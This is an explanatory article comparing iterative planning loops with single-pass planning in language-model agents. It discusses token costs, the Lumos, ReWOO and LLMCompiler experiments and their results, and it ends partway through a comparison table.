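# Iterative planning loops and single-pass planning in language-model agents: cost, use of feedback, and when extra rounds do not help

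## Plans, actions and observations in language-model agents

A language-model agent is a system in which a large language model (a program that reads and writes text) chooses actions to reach a goal, and other software carries them out. The actions are usually calls to tools such as a search engine, database, code interpreter or web browser. People use agents to answer questions that take several lookups, to fix software and to operate websites. Researchers also test them on text games and simulated households.

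A task of more than one step needs a plan. In single-pass planning, the model writes the complete plan before any tool runs. In an iterative loop, the model plans one step, a tool executes it, and the model reads the result before planning the next. Each cycle of planning, acting and reading is a round. The choice between the two methods depends on the resources the rounds use, what they let the agent adapt to, and whether they add anything.

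### Planning, grounding, execution, observation

A language model only produces text, so other software has to act on that text. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on agents for long tasks, call this software the harness. It runs the control loop, executes the tools, manages memory and retries after errors. They use "agent" strictly for the model and its prompting, though the word commonly includes the harness too.

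In *Agent Lumos*, Yin, Brahman and colleagues (2023) trained both iterative and single-pass agents and split the work among three components. Planning breaks the task into subgoals written in ordinary language, grounding turns each subgoal into actions that a tool can execute, and execution runs those actions. For example, grounding turns the subgoal of finding out when Lowell Sherman lived into two actions: fetching an article about him and putting the question to a question-answering model. Because the subgoal names no tool, a developer can replace the search engine without changing the planner. In many other agents, the model writes tool calls directly, so planning and grounding happen in the same piece of output.

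An observation is whatever the tool or environment returns, such as a passage, a number, a web page or an error message. In *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) formally describe an environment with a state that the agent often cannot see in full. A web agent, for instance, may see only the current tab and have to infer the rest of the site. The agent therefore bases its next action on the history of all earlier observations, actions and rewards (numerical scores from the environment). A rule called the policy assigns a probability to each possible next action given that history. In a language-model agent, the model serves as the policy.

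### One question in both arrangements

Consider the question "Which company has more employees: Google or the parent company of Instagram?" For a person it has two steps, finding out who owns Instagram and then comparing the head counts. Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, who use the question as an illustration, break it into four tool calls over a database. With simplified tool names, a single-pass plan looks like this:

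```
$0 = find("Google")
$1 = find("Instagram")
$2 = parent_company($1)
$3 = compare($0, $2, "employees")
```

`$0`, `$1` and `$2` are placeholders for the results of earlier lines, which the harness fills in during execution. The model writes all four lines in one call, from the question, the list of tools and some worked examples. The plan works even though it never mentions Meta, the parent company. The two searches do not depend on each other, so the harness can run them in either order or at the same time. The longest chain of dependent calls has length three, going from Instagram to its parent company to the comparison. Otani and colleagues call this length the depth of the question and treat it as one measure of difficulty.

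In an iterative loop the model receives almost the same prompt as in single-pass planning. Otani and colleagues changed only the instruction, from "generating the entire plan" to "generating one action at a time". In the first round the model writes the search for Google, and the harness runs it and adds the result to the prompt. In the second round the model searches for Instagram. In the third it looks up the parent company and gets the result Meta, and in the fourth it compares Meta with Google. The tools do the same work as in the single-pass run. The model reads three intermediate results before the comparison, but on this run none of them gives it a reason to act differently.

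Suppose the database stores head counts under the name `employee_counts`, a kind of mismatch that Otani and colleagues discuss. The comparison returns an error. In the loop, the model reads the error in its next round and can try another name. A single-pass plan with no provision for failure ends without an answer. Replanning on failure can fix this. The harness runs the complete plan and calls the model again only when a step fails, passing along everything that has happened so far.

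In Otani and colleagues' notation, π is the model, q is the question, a is an action, o is an observation and P is a plan. The sign ∼ means that the model generates the term on its left from the terms in the brackets.

- Iterative loop, step t: aₜ ∼ π(q, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)
- Single-pass planning: P ∼ π(q)
- Replanning after a failure at step k: P′ ∼ π(q, a₁, o₁, …, aₖ, oₖ)

For t = k + 1, the brackets of the loop and of the replanning agent contain the same things. An agent that replans on failure therefore has the same information when it replans as an agent in a loop, but uses it less often. Otani and colleagues infer that a single-pass planner with a suitable trigger for replanning should do as well as a loop, with fewer calls to the model. This depends heavily on the trigger. In their database tests, a call counts as failed when it returns no valid result, so a valid-looking record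 for the wrong company would not trigger replanning.

### Tokens, the context window and the repeated history

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how text is converted for the model and back in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. Software translates the prompt into input tokens, integers that index entries in the model's vocabulary. The model then produces output tokens, which the software turns back into text. A token is often a word or part of one, and providers usually charge by the token. Each model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, and both input and output count towards it.

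The model carries nothing over from one call to the next. When it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole text again. By the third round of the Instagram question, the prompt holds the instructions, the tool descriptions, the question, two tool calls and two results. Without the earlier calls and results, the model would have no record of the search for Google. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* states that, by default, each request to a Claude model must include the full conversation history.

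Some APIs let an agent send less text with each request. Anthropic is testing "message threads", in which its server keeps the conversation for a short time and later requests contain only new messages. OpenAI offers a similar option, but Codex does not use it, partly so that it can serve customers who do not allow OpenAI to store their data. With either option, the model still needs the earlier text as input. An agent can also shorten the transcript itself. As Bolin explains, a Codex session may include hundreds of tool calls, enough to exhaust the context window, so past a certain length Codex replaces the conversation with a smaller set of items that represents it. The growing prompt is the main reason loops cost more, and a single-pass planner mostly avoids this because it calls the model so rarely.

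### Equivalent names, and the systems in between

Researchers have independently given the two arrangements different names. *Understanding the planning of LLM agents* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls them decomposition-first and interleaved methods. *AdaPlanner* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) calls them open-loop and closed-loop, terms from control engineering, where a closed loop feeds results back into the controller. Many people call the iterative loop "ReAct-style", after a 2022 prompting method.

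| Source | Single-pass planning | Iterative loop | What the words distinguish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otani and colleagues | full-horizon | single-step-horizon | how many steps the model plans before a tool runs |
| Huang and colleagues | decomposition-first | interleaved | whether the model splits up the whole task at the start |
| Chen and colleagues | plan-then-execute | interleaved | when the agent commits to a plan |
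| Sun and colleagues, Li and colleagues | open-loop | closed-loop | whether observations can change later actions |
| Yin and colleagues | OnePass | Iterative | whether subgoals come all at once or one at a time |
| Common usage | plan-first | ReAct-style | resemblance to a known method |

The terms agree on the pure cases but differ on others. Huang and colleagues classify chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers and uses no tools, as interleaved, while Sun and colleagues classify it as open-loop. ProgPrompt, a system that writes a plan as program code, is decomposition-first in Huang and colleagues' classification and closed-loop in Sun and colleagues'. Replanning on failure is the hardest case to classify. Otani and colleagues count it as full-horizon planning, but it also fits the definition of a closed loop because an observation can change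 the plan. A result that favours closed-loop agents therefore does not necessarily favour planning one step at a time.

Most systems in use lie somewhere between the two. Codex runs a loop, but one of its tools, `update_plan`, lets the model write down a plan and revise it as the work goes on. Otani and colleagues observe that coding agents increasingly split up a task in advance and run tool calls in batches. Chen and colleagues place systems on a spectrum from a complete advance plan to a search over many possible continuations. In their view, a system's place on it depends more on how uncertain its environment is than on how sophisticated its model is. That is a plausible pattern in the literature, though they acknowledge that nobody has yet tested it cleanly.

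### From robot plans to ReAct and after

The use of separate programs for planning and execution predates language models. Around 1970, researchers at the Stanford Research Institute used two such programs to control Shakey, a wheeled robot. STRIPS used a stored description of the rooms, doors and boxes to search for a complete sequence of actions that would reach the goal, and PLANEX1 executed the sequence. Munson (1971) justified such a division in *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment*, arguing that a robot whose software cannot fully model its surroundings must monitor whether its plan is succeeding.

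*Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes how PLANEX1 monitored a plan's execution. For each point in the plan, PLANEX1 computed the minimal set of facts that had to hold for the remaining steps to succeed. Before every action, it tested these sets, starting from the end of the plan, and executed the step after the first set it could prove. It therefore skipped steps whose effects already held and repeated steps that had failed. If it could prove none of the sets, it called STRIPS for a new plan.

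Fikes traces an imagined run in which the robot must push three boxes together using a description of the building that contains errors. The robot bumps into a box missing from the description, records it and tries again. It learns that two of the boxes are already side by side, so PLANEX1 omits the step of pushing them together. Then it finds a closed door that should be open. STRIPS plans a detour through another room, and the robot resumes the original plan at its last step. PLANEX1 tests the situation before every action, but STRIPS replans only once. A language-model loop tests the situation and replans in the same model call, although the two jobs can be separated.

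*Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) lists three things an execution monitor must determine at every step: whether the plan has produced the expected results so far, which part has to come next, and whether that part can be carried out in the current state of the world. *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE* (Wilkins, 1984) describes similar monitoring and replanning for another planning program.

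Language-model agents receive feedback as text. *Inner Monologue* (2022) describes robots that continually add new information from the environment to their planning prompt. A few months later, *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) set out the cycle of thought, action and observation that gave the iterative loop its popular name. A thought is free text in which the model might divide up the question, pick a fact out of the last observation or decide to reword a search. It affects only the prompt. The agent sends an action to the environment and receives the reply as an observation. For question answering, the agent had three actions: search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on that page, and finish with an answer.

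Yao and colleagues tested ReAct with PaLM-540B on HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions, which require several facts and may require the agent to use one fact to look up the next. ReAct gave exactly the right answer to 27.4% of them, compared with 25.7% for the same agent without thoughts and 29.4% for chain-of-thought prompting. On Fever, a fact-checking test, ReAct scored 60.9% and chain-of-thought 56.3%. In a sample of HotpotQA failures, the researchers attributed 47% of ReAct's to faulty reasoning, including cases where the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions. The scores are far out of date, but a more important limitation now is that none of the methods compared wrote a full list of tool calls in advance, so the experiment provides evidence about the value of thoughts and tools but very little about whether an agent should plan one step at a time.

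Plan-first systems followed in 2023. Huang and colleagues describe HuggingGPT, in which a language model divides a request into sub-tasks, identifies the dependencies between them, and assigns them to specialised models. They also describe Plan-and-Solve, which prompts the model to devise a plan and then carry it out. *ReWOO* (2023) applied the idea to tool use, with placeholders for evidence the agent had not yet collected. Huang and colleagues argue that planning in advance keeps the sub-tasks tied to the original task, but that a single error can make the plan fail unless the system can adjust it. Interleaved planning tolerates errors better, but over a long run the model may drift from the goal.

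*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later cast doubt on the loop. It examined ReAct on tasks such as ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, and attributed its performance to the close similarity between the worked examples in the prompt and the task, rather than to interleaving reasoning with action. Otani and colleagues also question the evidence against single-pass planning. Many studies, they point out, gave the single-pass planner no way to replan, so its poor results may reflect that limitation rather than planning in advance.

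## An experiment that trained both kinds of agent

In 2023, Yin and colleagues trained the kind of single-pass agent that the ReAct tests lacked, along with an iterative agent. They built both from the same language model, worked solutions and tools, and called the system Lumos. They published the final version of the paper in August 2024 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The models are now several generations old and their scores matter little in themselves, but the comparison is still useful because the two agents differed so little.

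The main experiments used Meta's open model Llama 2 in its version with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). For each agent, the researchers fine-tuned one copy as a planner and another as a grounding module by training each copy further on examples of its job.

### What each planner reads

Let T be the task, I the list of available actions with their arguments, s a subgoal, A a list of actions, and e the result of executing them. Let π_plan be the planner and π_ground the grounding module.

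- Single-pass planning: S = π_plan(T) = {s₁, …, sₙ}
- Single-pass grounding: A = π_ground(T, I, S)
- Iterative planning, round t: sₜ = π_plan(T, s₁, e₁, …, sₜ₋₁, eₜ₋₁)
- Iterative grounding, round t: Aₜ = π_ground(T, I, s₁, A₁, …, sₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁, sₜ)

Yin and colleagues illustrate the system with the question of who lived longer, Lowell Sherman or Jonathan Kaplan. The single-pass planner writes three subgoals in one call: find Sherman's lifespan, find Kaplan's, and compare them. The grounding module then writes all seven actions in one call and names the results `R1` to `R7`. The last action is `R7 = Calculator(R3 > R6)`, where `R3` and `R6` are placeholders for the two lifespans.

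The iterative planner writes only the first subgoal. The grounding module turns it into three actions, and the tools return 46 years. The harness then prompts the planner with this result and the question of whether to stop planning. The planner outputs "no" and the second subgoal, and the loop repeats until the planner's output is to stop. Three subgoals take about seven calls to the two trained models, compared with two in the single-pass agent.

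In the formulas, only the planner takes the results, e, as input. The iterative grounding module receives earlier subgoals and actions but not e, so it too refers to past results by name and leaves the software to fill them in. Any benefit from the loop must therefore come through the wording of the next subgoal or the decision to stop. The Sherman question gets no such benefit, because the next subgoal would be to find Kaplan's lifespan whether Sherman had lived to 46 or 90.

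### Training data from worked solutions

To create training examples, Yin and colleagues collected problems that already had correct solutions and had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, rewrite those solutions as subgoals and actions. Each prompt included four or five examples of the conversion. The researchers chose not to have GPT-4 solve the tasks itself because it got only about 20% of steps right on Mind2Web, a test of operating websites, and its mistakes would have ended up in the training data.

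In one example, Peter takes $2 to a shop, buys soda at $0.25 an ounce and leaves with $0.50. The existing solution finds that he spent $1.50 and so bought 6 ounces. With the subgoals slightly reworded, the converted version is:

```
Subgoal 1: Work out what Peter spent on soda.
  R1 = Calculator(2 - 0.5) = 1.5
Subgoal 2: Work out how many ounces that bought.
  R2 = Calculator(R1 / 0.25) = 6
```

The conversion produced planning examples from 19,386 mathematics problems, 19,048 multi-hop questions, 15,941 questions about pictures and 1,007 web tasks. For the iterative planner, the researchers arranged each solution as a conversation, with results placed between the subgoals. The public release, ai2lumos' *Lumos for Complex QA Agent*, has separate planning and grounding data for each version. The amounts are nearly equal, with about 19,400 planning examples for the single-pass agent and 19,000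 for the iterative one.

This method keeps the comparison fair, but it probably limited what the iterative planner could learn. The source solutions were correct, so the results in the training conversations were mostly correct too, and the planner had little chance to learn what to do after a search finds nothing or returns the wrong page.

### Scores and running times

The researchers trained separate agents for question answering, pictures and mathematics. They tested each agent on two datasets, only one of which had supplied training examples.

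| Test | Kind of problem | In training data? | Single-pass | Iterative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | yes-or-no questions needing several facts | yes | 60.6 | 65.7 | +5.1 |
| HotpotQA | multi-hop questions | no | 39.2 | 45.9 | +6.7 |
| A-OKVQA | questions about photographs | yes | 70.1 | 71.3 | +1.2 |
| ScienceQA | science questions with pictures | no | 56.9 | 58.4 | +1.5 |
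| GSM8K | school arithmetic in words | yes | 50.5 | 47.1 | −3.4 |
| SVAMP | short arithmetic problems in words | no | 65.5 | 63.6 | −1.9 |

All scores are percentages of correct answers. For HotpotQA, GPT-4 judged whether an answer meant the same as the reference answer. When answers had to match the reference wording exactly, the scores fell to 24.9 and 29.4, and the gap narrowed to 4.5 points.

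The HotpotQA gain is the best supported of the six. It comes from three random samples of 1,000 questions, and a gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance even in one of them. The StrategyQA samples had only 300 questions each, so the 5.1-point difference is about 15 questions per sample. The picture results are close to a tie.

The iterative agent was slower on both timed tests. For 100 GSM8K problems, the single-pass agent took 102 seconds and the iterative agent took 851. For 100 HotpotQA questions, the times were 556 and 1,007 seconds. Both agents ran on two graphics processors that handled 16 problems at a time, so these times measure throughput. The single-pass agent averaged about one second per GSM8K problem, but a single user would wait longer than that for an answer.

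The loop multiplied the time by eight on GSM8K's arithmetic problems but by less than two on HotpotQA. Yin and colleagues do not break the times down. However, the single-pass agent took more than five times as long on HotpotQA as on GSM8K, although it called the planner and the grounding module once each for both. The extra time probably went on searches and on the model that answered questions from the retrieved text. Both agents need those lookups, so the loop's own overhead is a smaller share of the total on HotpotQA. The loop got about seven more correct answers per hundred on HotpotQA with 451 extra seconds, and about three fewer on GSM8K with 749 extra seconds.

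### Shirley Temple, Madonna and the number nine

Yin and colleagues explain the pattern with two examples. In the HotpotQA example, the agents must find which government position was held by the actress who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The iterative agent looks up the actress, gets the name Shirley Temple, and then asks what government position Temple held. The single-pass agent also begins by asking who the actress was, but it has to write its second subgoal before it gets an answer. It writes a subgoal about the government position held by Madonna, who has nothing to do with the question.

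In the arithmetic example, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the problem asks for the total distance. The first subgoal is to count the sprints, which gives 3 × 3 = 9. The second is to multiply that count by 60. The researchers point out that the second subgoal would be the same even if the first result were 10,000. The planner can therefore write both subgoals at the start, and the calculator can use the result of the first in the second.

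A language model writes from left to right, so when the single-pass planner reaches subgoal t, it has already read T and its own subgoals s₁ to sₜ₋₁. The iterative planner has also read the results e₁ to eₜ₋₁. Those results can help it only if they bear on what the next subgoal should be. Otherwise, the two planners have the same task and should do it equally well. This is a special case of a more general test for useful rounds, which is whether an observation could change the next action.

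The explanation is plausible for question answering, but the Madonna error is weaker evidence for the loop than it looks. The planner could have used a placeholder such as "the person found in subgoal 1" instead of inventing a name for the actress. Lumos already used placeholders in its actions, but nothing forced the planner to use them in the ordinary-language subgoals, where the error occurred.

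Other figures from Yin and colleagues suggest that single-pass planning was not the whole problem. They list scores for two agents that used GPT-3.5-turbo, a larger OpenAI model, with prompts and no fine-tuning. ReWOO, the single-pass system with placeholders, got 66.6% on StrategyQA and 42.4% on HotpotQA. ReAct, the loop, got 64.6% and 40.8%, though it was two points ahead on exact matches for HotpotQA. These agents differ in more than when they plan, so the figures do not overturn the Lumos result. But they make it hard to treat a loss of five or seven points as typical of planning in advance. That loss may have been specific to a small planner that made up names.

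The quality of the tools mattered at least as much. In the main comparison, both agents used GPT-3.5-turbo to answer questions from retrieved passages. Replacing GPT-3.5-turbo with GPT-4 raised the iterative agent's HotpotQA score from 45.9% to 56.8%. Replacing it with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 lowered the score to 37.3%, below the single-pass agent's score with GPT-3.5-turbo.

More frequent planning did not help either. Yin and colleagues trained a variant of the iterative agent in which each subgoal corresponded to exactly one action. It scored 63.3% on StrategyQA and 44.3% on HotpotQA, slightly below the ordinary version. The planner gains little from reading the passage a search has just returned if the next action is always to extract the answer from it.

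### The unexplained loss on arithmetic

The sprint example explains why iterative planning did not help on arithmetic, but not why it hurt. If 9 and 10,000 lead to the same next subgoal, the iterative agent should have tied with the single-pass agent, but it did worse on both tests.

The gap could be due to chance. *Husky* (Kim, Paranjape and colleagues, 2024), a later study of a similar agent, lists 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test, so the gap of 3.4 points is about 45 problems. If the two runs are independent samples, the 95% margin of error is roughly 3.8 points, slightly larger than the gap itself. But single-pass planning also scored higher with the larger Lumos agents, which have 13 billion parameters: 55.4% against 51.9% for iterative planning on GSM8K, and 69.3% against 66.3% on SVAMP. All four gaps favor single-pass planning. The comparisons share training data and test problems,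 so they are not independent, but a small real loss from iterative planning seems more likely than none.

One possible cause, suggested by the formulas, is that the single-pass grounding module reads all the subgoals before it writes any action, while the iterative one writes the first actions without the later subgoals. This could matter in algebra, where the right way to define a variable in the first step may depend on the equation in the third. The results of earlier steps could also mislead the iterative planner. A number that looks like a final answer might lead it to stop too early, and a wrong number might distort the next subgoal, which a single-pass planner would have written correctly without seeing that number. Yin and colleagues tested none of these possibilities, and we can't distinguish them from the scores alone.

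The researchers also trained a single model to write both subgoals and actions, with no separate grounding module. They state that both versions of Lumos beat it. Their figures support this for the iterative version, but the single-pass version scored lower than the combined model on four of the six tests, including StrategyQA (60.6% against 62.3%) and HotpotQA (39.2% against 39.6%). It scored higher only on arithmetic, by 5.0 points on GSM8K and 3.8 on SVAMP. Separating planning from grounding seems to have helped single-pass planning most on arithmetic. Some of the gap between the two Lumos agents may therefore come from how the grounding module works rather than from when the plan is made.

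### What the experiment left out

Neither agent could recover from a mistake. Yin and colleagues list among their limitations that Lumos could not diagnose an error and replan after an invalid result or a wrong turn. The iterative agent could consider a bad result when choosing its next subgoal, but it could not go back and repair an earlier one. The single-pass agent could not make a new plan when a step failed, a handicap that Otani and colleagues noticed in many such studies. The experiment therefore measures only one of the advantages people usually claim for loops, the ability to use what a lookup has found, and leaves out the ability to recover when a lookup fails.

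Both planners were also small models from 2023, with 7 or 13 billion parameters. Such a planner is more likely than a current model to write "Madonna" in a plan, which would tend to exaggerate the benefit of the loop on questions. It is also more likely to make mistakes in a long conversation, which would tend to exaggerate the harm on arithmetic. The direction of the overall bias is hard to guess.

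The most important omission is web tasks, where the case for a loop is strongest. Yin and colleagues trained no single-pass web agent, reasoning that the planner must read each changed page before choosing the next action. Their iterative agent got 27.6% of steps right on Mind2Web, against 22.6% for GPT-4. This comparison is evidence about the value of training on web tasks and doesn't help decide when an agent should plan.

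### Later replications and extensions

The closest thing to a replication is Kim and colleagues' test of Husky, an iterative agent, against several others. They re-ran the published Lumos models and gave every agent the same tools, which removes a common source of unfairness. But they report only one Lumos score per test, so the re-run does not compare the two versions of Lumos. A better check is their comparison of three agents prompted on the same 7-billion-parameter model, Tulu 2. These were ReAct and two single-pass systems, ReWOO and Chameleon.

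| Test | ReAct (iterative) | ReWOO (single-pass) | Chameleon (single-pass) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.4 | 52.2 | 64.4 |
| MATH | 21.0 | 28.7 | 30.3 |
| DeepMind Mathematics | 27.8 | 53.7 | 41.9 |
| MathQA | 31.9 | 25.4 | 39.3 |
| StrategyQA | 62.0 | 58.0 | 60.7 |
| HotpotQA (exact match) | 24.4 | 22.1 | 24.8 |
| Bamboogle (exact match) | 37.6 | 33.6 | 39.2 |

Kim and colleagues cite Chameleon's mathematics results as support for the Lumos finding that single-pass planning does better in mathematics. Chameleon beat ReAct on all four mathematics tests, but ReWOO beat ReAct on only two. On the three question-answering tests at the bottom of the table, ReAct scored higher than ReWOO on all three and lower than Chameleon on two, by small margins. Chameleon and ReWOO, the two single-pass systems, often differ from each other by more than either differs from ReAct, which plans in a loop. These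 results therefore partly support the Lumos finding on mathematics but provide very little support for its finding on question answering.

Husky's scores suggest that loops are not always bad at arithmetic. Husky plans one step at a time, and it reached 77.9% on GSM8K when DeepSeekMath, a specialised mathematics model, did the calculations. With the same planner but Tulu 2 doing the calculations, it scored 49.3%. That difference of almost 29 points is more than eight times the gap between the two Lumos agents. DeepSeekMath scored higher still, 83.2%, when it wrote out its reasoning in one pass without a planner. Kim and colleagues suspect that its training had included a lot of material from GSM8K. The basic version of Husky beat DeepSeekMath's unaided reasoning on six of ten groups of problems from two other mathematics collections.

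Other researchers have reused Lumos without repeating the experiment. *IntrAgent* (2026), a study of retrieving information from scientific papers, adapted the iterative question-answering planner as a baseline. The study had a stronger external model write the final answer and left out the single-pass version.

*Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) partly supplies the missing web comparison. It fine-tuned a planner and an executor from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and tested them on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on working copies of websites. The agent completed 43.63% of the tasks with a single plan written at the start and 53.94%, or 17 more tasks, with a new plan after every step. With two less thoroughly trained executors, the gains were 6 and 15 percentage points. The replanning version was also trained on extra examples of replanning, so the two versions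 differed in training as well as in when they planned.

One of their tasks is to follow the top contributor to a GitHub project, which has the same structure as the Corliss Archer question. The first plan can only refer to "the top contributor". Once the executor has opened the list of contributors, the planner can write the person's name into the next plan. The fixed-plan agent could still cope with this, unlike the one in Lumos, because its executor read every page before acting. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) uses a similar arrangement for its fixed plans. The planner sees only the goal and a first screenshot, but the executor receives the browser's current state at every step. In both studies, the fixed-plan agent therefore already loops at the level of individual actions. The 10-point gain that Erdogan and colleagues found comes from revising the plan on top of that loop. Neither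 their work nor Lumos tested a web agent that planned every click in advance.

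## How a single-pass plan uses results it has not seen

A single-pass plan can avoid guesses like the "Madonna" in Lumos by stating in advance what to do with whatever result a step returns. The simplest way is to use a placeholder for one result, as in the Instagram plan. A dependency graph also records which steps have to wait for others, so the rest can run at the same time. A generated program can add branches and loops, so a result can affect which steps run and how often.

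### Placeholders in ReWOO

The agent in *ReWOO*, short for "reasoning without observation", has a planner, a worker and a solver. The planner is a language model that reads the question, the tool descriptions and some worked examples, then writes a list of steps. Each step has a sentence of explanation and a tool call, and the results are named `#E1`, `#E2` and so on. Later calls can include these names in their inputs. The worker runs the calls in order, replacing each name with the text that the earlier call returned. The solver, another language-model call, reads the question, the plan and all the results, and writes the answer.

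One published run starts from a trivia question: who featured on Melanie C's single "Never Be the Same Again" and died in a car accident in 2002? Condensed, the plan is:

```
#E1 = Wikipedia["Melanie C"]
#E2 = LLM["Who featured on the single?", context: #E1]
#E3 = Wikipedia[#E2]
#E4 = LLM["Did #E2 die in a car accident in 2002?", context: #E2]
```

The planner writes the third line without the name of the person whose article it needs. When the worker reaches that line, `#E2` holds the name Lisa "Left Eye" Lopes, so the worker searches for Lopes. `LLM` is a separate call to a language model, which the plan uses here to extract an answer from a passage. The plan can therefore include steps that read results, although the planner itself reads none.

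The answer was right, but the plan worked less well than that suggests. The search for Melanie C failed and returned only a list of similar titles, so the model behind `#E2` almost certainly named Lopes from memory. The last line also uses the wrong placeholder, passing on the name in `#E2` as context instead of the article in `#E3`.

Since the planner never reads tool output, developers can train it on plans alone. The ReWOO researchers had a GPT-3.5 model write 4,000 plans, kept about 2,000 that led to correct answers, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on those plans. As a planner, the smaller model roughly matched GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA, TriviaQA and StrategyQA.

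### ReWOO's results in 2023

The main experiments ran both ReWOO and ReAct on GPT-3.5-turbo with the same tools, and measured accuracy with a GPT-4-based scorer. These experiments are now mostly of historical interest, but people still cite them as evidence for planning in advance.

| Test | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought | ReAct | ReWOO | Tokens, ReAct | Tokens, ReWOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
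| HotpotQA | 37.8 | 41.6 | 40.8 | 42.4 | 9,795 | 1,986 |
| TriviaQA | 80.6 | 78.6 | 59.4 | 66.6 | 4,213 | 1,341 |
| GSM8K | 26.8 | 67.4 | 62.0 | 62.4 | 1,874 | 1,089 |
| StrategyQA | 64.6 | 56.0 | 64.6 | 66.6 | 1,686 | 1,287 |
| PhysicsQuestions | 52.8 | 62.2 | 64.1 | 66.0 | 2,163 | 1,226 |
| SportsUnderstanding | 68.0 | 53.3 | 58.6 | 61.3 | 1,720 | 854 |

ReWOO scored higher than ReAct on all six tests, mostly by very little. The physics test has only 53 questions, so its gap of 1.9 points is a single question. On HotpotQA, ReAct gave more answers that matched the reference exactly, 32.2% against 30.4%. The table does support the conclusion that ReWOO used far fewer tokens without losing accuracy overall. The saving ranged from 24% on StrategyQA to 80% on HotpotQA, where the prompt contained six worked examples and ReAct sent them again in every round. ReWOO's token equations account for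 this repetition.

*ReWOO* reports an average "absolute" accuracy gain of 4.4% over ReAct across six tests, but its table implies a gain of about 2.6 percentage points. ReAct averages 58.3%, so this is a relative gain of about 4.5%, and the published figure looks like a relative gain mislabeled as absolute. The same error seems to affect a seventh test, on the 2023 State of the Union address. The paper reports an absolute gain of 8% there, but the scores are 70.2% and 64.8%, a difference of 5.4 points, or 8.3% in relative terms.

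A more serious problem for both agents is that the model often did better without tools. On TriviaQA, direct answering used about 43 tokens per question and beat ReWOO by 14 points and ReAct by 21. One of the two tool-free methods also had the best score on arithmetic and on sports. Both agents beat direct answering, which scored 52.7%, on the State of the Union questions, which needed recent facts. Much of what these tests measured was therefore whether searching interfered with what the model already knew. Adding tools made this worse. The researchers examined 20 questions that ReWOO answered correctly with two tools but missed with seven, and 17 involved a misused tool, such as a search for a celebrity on Yelp, the restaurant review site.

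### What went wrong in each agent

The researchers sampled 100 HotpotQA failures from each method and gave each one or more labels.

| Reason for failure | ReAct | ReWOO |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning went wrong or left the question | 76 | 51 |
| Wikipedia search returned nothing useful | 20 | 29 |
| Agent ran out of tokens | 18 | 0 |
| Evidence was right but the final answer was wrong | 3 | 11 |
| Question was ambiguous or its reference answer was wrong | 17 | 17 |

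When one tool failed, ReAct often switched to a second, returned to the first when that failed too, and kept alternating until it reached the model's 4,096-token limit. ReWOO could not loop this way because its list of steps is finite. Current models have much larger context windows, so an agent would reach the limit less often, but alternating between failing tools still wastes rounds.

ReWOO has more failures in two of the rows, and both increases are consistent with its design. It cannot reword a search that finds nothing. Its solver also had no room to reason, because the prompt told it to answer directly "with no extra words". The researchers thought a better prompt or a worked example might fix the second problem. If so, those 11 failures are due more to the prompt than to planning in advance.

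ReAct read its observations but did not always use them well. One HotpotQA question asks who made the 1989 comic book behind a film in which Jon Polito appeared. Both agents answered Dave Stevens, the creator of *The Rocketeer*. But the Wikipedia article they both retrieved dates the sale of the film rights to 1983, so the comic cannot be from 1989. Polito also appeared in *The Crow*, which is based on a 1989 comic. That title was in ReAct's first observation, but ReAct never looked it up.

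*ReWOO* reports another test on HotpotQA in which every tool returned "No evidence found." ReAct's accuracy dropped from 40.8% to 0 and ReWOO's from 42.4% to 13.2%. ReWOO's remaining correct answers must have come from what GPT-3.5 remembered, most likely in the solver, because a plan does not contain the missing facts and every tool was disabled, including the language model that served as one. *ReWOO* nevertheless presents the result as evidence that the method is robust when tools fail.

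The difference between the agents probably comes from how a run ends. ReWOO always calls the solver, which has to answer. ReAct answers only when the model chooses the finishing action, and a run may never reach it. Planning in advance helps here by guaranteeing the final call, but a developer could add the same call to a loop after a few failed searches. The researchers did not test that version. The 13.2% is still poor, since the same model scored 37.8% when it answered directly. Useless evidence and a plan built around it seem to have kept the model from using much of what it knew.

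### Dependency graphs in LLMCompiler

ReWOO's placeholders imply an order, because a step that uses `#E2` has to wait for that result. Kim, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling*, used this order to run independent steps at the same time. Their system, LLMCompiler, borrows the idea from compilers, which turn source code into machine instructions and look for instructions that can run in parallel.

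Their example asks how much Microsoft's market value would have to rise to exceed Apple's. In simplified form, the planner writes:

```
$1 = search("Microsoft market value")
$2 = search("Apple market value")
$3 = math("$2 / $1")
```

Lines 1 and 2 contain no placeholders, so a program called the task fetching unit sends both to the executor at once. When the two numbers come back, the unit puts them into line 3 and sends that too. The unit needs only a simple queue, not a language model. The planner also passes on each line as soon as it has written it, so the first search can start while the planner is still writing. On one test with slow tools, starting early cut the average time from 21.7 to 16.7 seconds.

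The table compares LLMCompiler with ReAct and with OpenAI's parallel function calling, which lets the model request several independent calls in one round. On the first two tests, the ReAct agent had extra instructions not to stop early or repeat itself.

| Test | ReAct | OpenAI parallel calls | LLMCompiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, comparison questions | 62.5%, 7.1 s | 62.1%, 4.4 s | 62.0%, 4.0 s |
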